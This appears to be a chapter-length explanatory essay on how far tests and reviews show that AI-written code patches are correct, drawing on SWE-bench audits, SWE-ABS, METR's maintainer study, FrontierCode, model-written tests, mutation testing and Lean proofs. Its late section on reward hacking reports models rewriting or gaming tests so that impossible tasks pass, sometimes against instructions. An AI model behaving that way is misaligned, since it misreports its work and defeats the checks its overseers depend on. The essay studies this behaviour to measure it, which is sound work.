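SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran the rest of each project's tests on the 877 patches with which three agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' own fix passed.

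That fault is easy to repair, since the tests already exist. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to look for wrong patches that pass all the tests. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. This produced such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

One of the 260 concerned SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In a mode that postpones calculations, the library refused to create a point with ordinary coordinates, because it mistook them for imaginary numbers. In simplified form, these are the two fixes:

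```python
# The agent's patch: skip the check in this mode
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError

# The developers' patch: correct the check
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError
```

Both patches stop the false error, which is all the benchmark's tests check. But the agent's patch also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

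Another wrong patch to SymPy tried to catch an error called `SympifyError` where that name was not defined. Python looks up a name only when execution reaches it, and no test reached this one, so the tests missed the kind of mistake that Willison argues running the program should expose.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch may still be correct. Wang and colleagues studied 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, saving a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib had caused a crash. Both patches fixed the crash, but only the developers' patch preserved the chart's link to the drawing surface when someone saved and reopened it. The issue doesn't mention the link, so it is unclear whether the user needed it.

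Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. Six more fixed the problem only for some inputs. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' because the agent had added a change, such as special treatment for an input of zero, and 4 because it had left one out.

If the 22 are typical of all the patches that behaved differently, about 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong. This estimate is uncertain because 51 cases were undecided. If all of those were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

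### Writing tests that wrong patches fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues searched more thoroughly and on a larger scale in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They collected the 11,041 passing patches that the 30 highest-ranked agents had submitted by the end of 2025 and wrote new tests for all 500 tasks.

One task came from Django, which can start the command-line program of the PostgreSQL database. The task was to pass that program the password through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program. The Python function for this accepts only text. Here the agents' patches and the developers' differ by one conversion:

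```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # 25 of the agents' patches
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # the developers' patch
```

The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so both lines pass. But Django's settings are written in Python, where a password of 12345 without quotation marks is a number. With that password, the developers' line starts the database program, while the other line makes Python stop with an error.

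Yu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to find such gaps in four steps:

1. **Write more tests.** The model reads the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, and writes tests with more unusual inputs. It then rewrites any test that depends on an incidental detail of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. **Find code the tests never run.** Software traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. A second tool records which of those lines run during the tests, and the model writes tests for the others.
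3. **Create wrong patches that pass.** The model alters the developers' fix so that it behaves slightly differently but still passes the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each altered patch has to do with the issue and whether its behaviour really differs.
4. **Write tests that reject them.** For every wrong patch that also passes the new tests, the model writes one that the wrong patch fails and the developers' fix passes. If an altered patch turns out to be another correct solution and a test rejects it, the model loosens the test.

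For example, deleting `str()` from the Django fix produces an incorrect patch that passes the original test but fails one that uses a numeric password.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed.

The tests from the first step already exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Testing the lines that had never run raised this only to 198, while using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. This result shows that coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, can be a poor measure of a test suite, though it is a common one. The original test ran the password line, but not with an input that would make it fail.

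For an ICML presentation, the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake. In 46 the logic was wrong, and 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. Another 13 confused data types, as in the password example, and 12 failed at the edges of the permitted inputs, such as an empty list. A type checker might have found some of the 13, but only a suitable test or an attentive reader would find most of the other mistakes.

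"Wrong" here means that a patch fails a model-written test that uses the developers' fix as the standard. Such a test could reject a good patch that fixes the problem differently. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had a test that still required some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without these 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

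Some of the remaining verdicts are also debatable. The password task asks for a change in how Django starts a program, and a reader could say that a numeric password is the user's mistake. But the developers' fix handles numeric passwords, and maintainers of a project that already handled them would probably want to keep that behavior.

### Between 1% and 20%

An earlier method, UTBoost, also used a language model to write extra tests, but did not look for code that the tests had missed or create wrong patches to test against. On the same 11,041 patches it rejected only 105. The estimates from the different methods are therefore far apart:

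| Method | Passing patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All of the developers' tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual review | 877 | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 disputed tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The 877 patches came from other agents, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But UTBoost and SWE-ABS judged the same patches, and one found about 20 times as many errors as the other, so the number depends mostly on how thorough the testing is. The true figure may also be higher than 19.8%, because a patch that passes all the new tests may fail on an input that GPT-5 also missed.

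These counts also give a rough value for the odds formula. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each made 15,000 attempts. Suppose that the 8,857 patches that passed both the old and the new tests are correct and that the other 6,143 attempts are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 2,184 passed the original tests:

```
P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)  =  1 / (2,184/6,143)  ≈  2.8
```

Passing the original tests therefore raises the chance that a patch is correct from 59% to 80%. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than a successful compile when nearly everything compiles, and stronger than the evidence of security that functional tests provide. However, more than a third of the wrong patches also pass.

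### What maintainers would merge

A patch needs to do more than behave correctly, because a project's maintainers, the developers who decide what becomes part of the code, also have to read it and work with it for years. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

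The 296 patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of these rejections reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers, so a rejection is weak evidence of a serious fault. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks scores 50%.

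On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their disagreements. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points, and the published averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

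Many of the rejected patches worked. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. METR distinguishes patches that fail to resolve the issue or contain bugs, patches that break other code, and patches of poor quality, which may be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds are wrong in Yu and colleagues' sense, so the 24 points and their 20% measure different things.

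The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that did not do their main job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. By the published averages, about 57% of the AI patches that passed the tests were more than 80% of the way there, compared with about 85% of the human patches. So perhaps a fifth of the passing AI patches narrowly missed being merged, and many of those may have needed only tidying.

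METR cautions that the results don't show that the models were incapable of writing an acceptable patch. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and sends a revised version. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, but they could also recognise code that was already in the project, which may have helped the human patches.

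The models are also old by late 2026, and it is unclear whether the gap is closing. In METR's data, the merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. But the evidence for this difference is weak, and it shrinks to statistical noise if one counts only the models that were the best available at release.

Larger changes may do worse. In a smaller experiment, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks for which the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the developers' tests on 38% of them, but none of the patches that METR's staff then reviewed was ready to merge. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because the experiment had few tasks and its reviewers were different from those in the later study.

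### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be too strict, as many on SWE-bench Verified are. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and no one has yet audited the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out.

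In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One of these tasks concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue asks for the diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests begin like this:

```python
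from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, ...
```

The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`. Even if an agent draws perfect diagrams, the tests stop at the first line unless it happens to give a function that name and put it in the expected file.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy task describes a single missing solution to a type of equation, but its tests check three issues because the original pull request resolved all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

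A model can still pass such tests if the answer was in its training data. The 500 tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. With some prompting, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some tasks. Passing a task like this may be evidence of little more than memorization.

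The share of wrongly rejected patches looks much smaller in METR's study. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. Some of METR's models were weak enough to fail even when the tests were fair.

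OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Later in 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

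Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that are too lenient. The engineers named tests that check too little of the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues found far more lenient tests. When they strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, at least one passing patch failed in 97 of them (64.7%). By either count, the harder benchmark did not have better tests. The counts differ partly because Yu and colleagues included a task if a single patch from any of 13 agents failed, while OpenAI's reviewers looked only at 286 tasks that software had already marked as suspicious and would have missed a weak test on any other task.

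Strict tests change the calculation for SWE-bench Verified, which assumed that every correct patch passes. Suppose instead that a tenth of the correct ones fail. The 8,857 patches that survived all the tests are then 90% of the correct ones, and another 984 correct patches are among the 3,959 that failed:

```
P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)  =  0.90 / (2,184/5,159)  ≈  2.1
```

In this illustration, 80% of the patches that pass the tests are still correct, but so are a quarter of those that fail. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a failed compile, which proves that a program is wrong. An agent that keeps revising its code until such a test passes may replace a good solution with one that merely has the expected names.

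### Grading whether a patch is fit to merge

Newer benchmarks try to correct both errors. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented one in June on behalf of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark is meant to answer METR's question of whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

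Functional tests are still the core of the grading. A language model can adapt them to the names and error messages that the agent chose, so that a solution isn't rejected over a name like `get_annotation`. Other checks limit how many lines and which files a patch may change. Any tests the agent submits have to fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the bug is fixed cannot be testing the fix. A language model also reads the patch and scores it against written criteria, such as whether it follows the project's conventions.

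Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies. Before a task is used, its author must try to get a lazy or wrong solution accepted and check that an unusual but correct one passes. This is much like SWE-ABS, except that the grading is tested before anyone publishes a score.

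A blocker need not concern behaviour. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints all of a program's warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old command for the rest:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Today the user sees the same output as from the maintainer's version. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first of the two lines will go there. No functional test of the current program could detect this, but Lu and colleagues still count the patch as a failure. FrontierCode's failures therefore don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong.

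Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on what the company calls thoroughness. For example, if the task description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both.

OpenAI's auditors treated tests for unmentioned behaviour as a fault in the benchmark, but Cognition includes them deliberately. Its tests are meant to cover requirements that an agent can work out from the instructions and the existing code. That seems reasonable for a bug that occurs twice. It would not justify the SymPy task, where nothing in the description pointed to the other two issues. Numeric passwords fall somewhere between these cases, and people who disagree about what an agent should be able to work out will get different error rates from the same patches.

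The October scores, with those on the previous version for comparison, were:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Such scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have met all the blockers, and the true share is probably higher.

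Kimi K3 comes last in this table, although it had the highest share of working programs in Wu and colleagues' security study. The tasks differ, and Wu and colleagues also gave the agents long specifications, while FrontierCode's short descriptions leave much for them to infer. A model can be excellent at implementing a detailed specification but much worse at inferring requirements that aren't stated.

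Functional tests are attractive partly because two people who run the same test on the same program will normally get the same result, and neither has to understand the code. FrontierCode gives this up when it uses a language model to decide whether a patch is readable or follows a project's conventions. The verdict is an opinion in prose that no compiler can check. The maintainers calibrate these opinions, but they cannot turn them into rules that a machine could apply without judgement.

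Outsiders also cannot currently check Cognition's claim that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not learn them in training, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public, but this also let the answers get into the training data.

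## Tests written by the same model as the code

The tests on SWE-bench come from the developers who fixed the original problems. New code usually has no such tests, but a coding agent can write some itself. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that five of six leading models created their own test files in 62% to 99% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The sixth, GPT-5.2, did so in only 2.4%.

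A test is generated code too. It can be valid Python, run without an error and pass, and still be wrong about what the program should do. Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the model reads this as $100 or more:

```python
def total(order):
    if order >= 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order

def test_total():
    assert total(50) == 50
    assert total(100) == 90
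    assert total(150) == 135
```

Each `assert` line compares the program's answer with an expected one and reports a failure if they differ. All three pairs match, so the test passes. One of the three is for an order of exactly $100, the only amount for which the two readings give different totals. The customer should pay $100, but the code and the test both give $90 because the model wrote them from the same misreading.

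### When the code and the test share an error

The odds formula shows how much a shared misreading matters. Suppose a model misreads a fifth of the requests it receives, so 800 of 1,000 programs are correct. For simplicity, assume each request has only one possible misreading and every test includes the input that reveals it.

If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads a fifth of the requests, 640 of the 800 correct programs pass, and so do 40 of the 200 wrong ones, because their tests happen to contain the same mistake. A pass then raises the probability that a program is correct from 80% to 94%.

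Now suppose the model writes its own tests and repeats its misreading in 90% of the cases where the code is wrong, so 180 of the wrong programs pass. If the tests still misread a fifth of the requests overall, 780 of the correct programs pass, and a pass raises confidence only from 80% to 81%.

In general, let *e* be the share of requests that the code misreads, and suppose the tests misread the same share. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Then

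```
P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)  =  (1 − e + ρe) / (e + ρ(1 − e))
```

When *e* is 0.2, the ratio is 4 if the errors are independent, about 1.08 in the second case (where ρ is 0.875), and exactly 1 if the errors always coincide. The tests are equally accurate in all three cases, so the ratio falls only because their errors are not independent of the code's.

Silva and Perera's formula for combining test results assumes that a test is equally likely to be sound whether the code is right or wrong. If errors in the code and its tests are correlated, a test is less likely to be sound when the code is wrong, so the formula gives too much weight to a pass.

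### Tests that check too little or the wrong thing

Even without a shared misreading, a test can be useless because it checks almost nothing. The line `assert total(150) is not None` passes if the function returns any value other than `None`, so it would still pass if the function applied a 90% discount.

Other tests record what the code does instead of what it should do. A model might run the function on an order of 100, get 90 and copy that into the test as the expected value. This produces the same line as the example above, but here the model copied the mistake from the program rather than misreading the request a second time.

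The model can also miscalculate the expected value and write, for example, `assert total(150) == 130`, which fails on both the correct and incorrect versions of the code. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found failed expectations in the tests of all three systems it examined, including GPT-4o. The failing test makes the mistake visible, but an agent that relies on the test may change correct code to match it.

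Agents also write many test files that print values for a reader to judge. In the files that Chen and colleagues examined, print statements outnumbered assertions by about five to one. Printing helps an agent see what its program does, but it cannot make a test fail if a later change breaks the program.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write tests that expect faulty behavior. They inserted small faults, such as an altered comparison or number, into 145 changes that developers had merged into three Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could write a test to catch when shown the code with and without the fault.

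Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed. The researchers ran each final test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
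| Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A test reveals the fault only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct code. Tests that did the opposite, and so required the fault, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the model's test required that error.

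The instruction to revise each test until it passed on faulty code made such results likely, but Charoosaei and colleagues took this rule from existing test-writing tools. Those tools discard any test that still fails, so they would have discarded every test that found a fault and kept every test that could pass only if the code was faulty.

A test that requires a fault to pass will fail when somebody later fixes the fault, and the developer then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through up to 49 later changes to the projects. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still required their fault. In nearly all the remaining cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons.

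### Coverage and mutation testing

A test can run a line without checking that it works correctly, as the Django password showed. In the discount example, orders of $50 and $150 run every line and give 100% coverage, but neither shows what happens at exactly $100.

Mutation testing is a stricter measure. Software inserts small faults into the program, one at a time, and counts how many of them make a test fail. Four such faults in the discount function give these results:

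| Inserted fault | Tests with 50 and 150 | Tests with 50, 100 and 150 |
|---|---|---|
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | Caught | Caught |
| The last line returns 0 | Caught | Caught |
| `100` becomes `101` | Missed | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Caught |

The two-order test catches half of the faults despite its full coverage. Adding the order of 100 raises the score to four out of four, but the last "fault" is the correct program. Mutation testing takes the existing code as its standard, so the model's test scores higher for rejecting the correct program. A high mutation score shows that the tests will detect changes to the code, but not that the original code was correct.

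Even the tests of established projects miss many inserted faults. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, the developers' tests caught 59% of them in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The true detection rates are probably higher, because the researchers chose changes the tests did not fully cover, and some of those changes may have had no effect any test could detect.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, show that coverage can reveal little about model-written tests. They had five models, most of them small, write solutions to standard Python problems, and collected programs that ran but gave some wrong answers. The models then wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

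When the models saw the faulty program, their tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when they worked from the description alone. All five models did worse after seeing the code, although the tests ran between 95% and 99% of the program's lines in both conditions.

The models seem to have assumed that the program's behaviour was correct. Giving them the task description along with the code, rather than the code alone, improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Tests based on the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did but detected more faults, which suggests that their expected values were better. Writing more tests did not make up for this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 tested its own code and could see it, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but caught fewer faults.

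If every correct program passed, these detection rates would give the following ratios:

```
tests written after the code        1 / (1 − 0.14)  ≈  1.16
tests written from the description  1 / (1 − 0.25)  ≈  1.33
```

If a program has an even chance of being correct, a pass would raise confidence in it to 54% in the first case and 57% in the second. Both figures are pessimistic, because Konstantinou and colleagues dropped the most obvious faults and kept the program for each problem that failed the fewest reference tests. A pass would raise confidence more if the faults were easier to detect, though the tests based on the description might still be better.

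### Asking a model to look for a fault

Models do much better at finding a bug when they know there is one. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Salesforce researchers, gave 12 models 173 faulty programs for 76 programming-contest problems. Various models had written the programs, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The researchers told the 12 models that the program was wrong and asked for one test to prove it. A test counted only if the faulty program failed it and a correct human-written solution passed it.

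On average, 86% of the tests used an input that the problem allowed, but only 61% exposed the fault. That second rate ranged from 26% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, and its average fell to 50% when the models first had to decide whether the program was wrong at all. Every program in the set was wrong, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would reject a correct one.

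Choosing the right input was harder than predicting the right output. In the discount example, this would mean that a model often omits an order of exactly $100 but usually gives the correct total when it includes one. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggested instead that the expected values were harder to get right. A likely reason for the difference is that a model asked to find a fault checks the program against the problem statement, while a model asked only for tests tends to treat the program as correct.

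The two studies also used different models and different faults, so the gap between 61% and 14% does not measure the effect of the instruction alone. But it takes almost no effort to tell a model that its code contains a mistake and ask for an input that exposes the mistake. A developer who does this can expect false alarms when the code is correct.

A good test doesn't guarantee a good repair. In the same study, models that knew a program was faulty repaired it 48% of the time without a test. When they had to write a test first, the rate fell to 42%, apparently because tests that missed the fault misled them. When both their own test and a separately supplied one exposed the fault, they repaired the program about 64% of the time with either their own test or no test, and 58% of the time with the supplied one.

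*SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports a better result for bugs that a user has described. An agent that used generated tests to reproduce the reported bug beat strong rival agents with all five models tried, on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The model has an advantage here that it lacks with new code, because it can discard any test that the old program passes.

Telling an agent to write tests may achieve very little. Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with its usual prompt and 359 when asked to write new test files. Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 to 366 with the same kind of request. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks when told not to write test files.

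None of these differences is statistically significant, though for Kimi K2 Thinking, which lost 13, the data are consistent with a true loss of up to about six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result shows only that new test files added little to what these agents were already doing, not that testing is useless. Leaving out the new test files nearly halved the text Kimi K2 Thinking had to process.

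### Giving the test an independent source

A model that writes tests before the code, or in a conversation that does not contain the code, cannot copy the program's mistakes into the tests. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, tests written this way caught 25% of the faults. They kept their advantage over tests written with the code in view when the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer. The model can still misread "over 100" both when it writes the tests and when it writes the code, so errors in the two remain partly correlated.

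*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested a similar approach on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models wrote expected results from the requirements without seeing the code, and their answers agreed more with the requirements than with the program. Ten bugs are too few to give a reliable rate, and the researchers derived each requirement from the known fix, so the requirements were probably clearer than most requests.

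A second model could write the tests instead. The VIBEPASS results are somewhat encouraging, since the models there mostly examined programs written by other models. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or underlying design, and also if they were individually more accurate. A tester from another company should therefore be more independent, but two leading models may share more errors than two weak ones. The study did not measure how well one model tests another's code.

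At Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, engineers have used mutation testing to decide which tests are worth keeping. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. Engineers supply a concern, such as a privacy fault that the company has had before.
2. A language model inserts a similar fault into existing code, and the software keeps it only if the current tests miss it.
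3. The model judges whether the altered code really behaves differently.
4. The model writes a test, and the software keeps it only if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered version.

In late 2024, this approach produced 571 new tests from 10,795 sections of code. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests only by line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at trial sessions for two messaging apps accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and considered 36% relevant to privacy. For at least one session, staff had already screened the tests by hand.

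Every test in this system demonstrably catches a fault, which rules out tests that check nothing. However, the original code is still the standard for correct behavior, so the tests can catch mistakes introduced later but not those already in the code.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reverses the rule by generating tests that pass on the old code but fail on the proposed new code. In the more successful version, a model infers the purpose of the change, lists ways it could go wrong and writes tests for those risks. The old code provides a standard independent of any mistake in the new code.

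A failure can still mean that the developer changed the behaviour on purpose. After automatic filtering, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 suspicious failures. The engineers confirmed eight as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures, and said that dismissing an alert took only a few minutes. The method suits changes to software that already works, but it can't check the first version of the discount function because there is no older version to compare it with.

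*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends that someone check the expected results against a specification or with the developers. For the discount, that means asking the shop owner what a $100 order should cost. The owner can answer without reading any code, and the answer does not depend on how the model interpreted the request.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

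In the discussion so far, the model has been trying to write code and tests that match the request. A model can also make the tests pass by changing them or by writing code that satisfies them without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without completing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests by changing the tests to contradict the task description. The models were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model that obeyed should never pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. When the SWE-bench tests also contradicted each other, so that no ordinary program could pass, GPT-5 still passed 54%.

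These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting the model hand the problem to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though this did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but they could still game the tests in some ways.

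The problem continued in 2026. In April, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, or 37.5% with the instruction. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

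A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so it should cheat less often on ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025) still found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested on programming problems they could solve honestly. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones cheated less often. But a model that can solve a task has little need to cheat on it, so the researchers could not rule out that these models still cheat on harder problems.

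*SpecBench* (2026) looks for the same behaviour in larger projects by comparing an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. For a database program, the visible tests might check each command separately, while the hidden ones combine several commands in one request. The benchmark counts any drop in pass rate on the hidden tests as reward hacking, which is too broad because an agent can honestly build each feature and overlook how they interact. Whatever the cause, the drop measures how far the visible tests overstate what works. A developer can make the same comparison by withholding a few tests until the agent has finished.

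## Code delivered with a machine-checked proof

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every input. A separate program checks each step and rejects an invalid proof, even if the same model wrote both the proof and the code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense"; the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code.

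This is the best case for formal syntax. But as the `mean` function showed, a wrong program can still satisfy a weak specification.

### How a proof checker rejects a bad argument

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. This is a complete Lean proof that if *a* is at most *b*, and *b* is at most *c*, then *a* is at most *c*:

```lean
theorem at_most (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
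  Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The first line lists what is given (three whole numbers and two facts about them, `h1` and `h2`), then states the conclusion after the last standalone colon. The second line proves it by applying a rule from Lean's library that joins two such facts if the first ends with the number that begins the second. Here that number is *b*, so the result is `a ≤ c`, which matches the stated conclusion.

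If a model writes `h2 h1` instead, the first fact ends with *c* and the second begins with *a*, so they do not join and Lean rejects the proof. A reader could easily miss a slip like this in a long argument written in English.

A proof about a real program can contain millions of steps. Models and other software can produce them by any method, because only the proof checker has to be correct. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describes this component as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

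Lean can accept a file that proves nothing if the user writes `sorry`, a keyword that marks a gap to fill in later, or declares an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including those that `sorry` introduces, so a reader can detect both.

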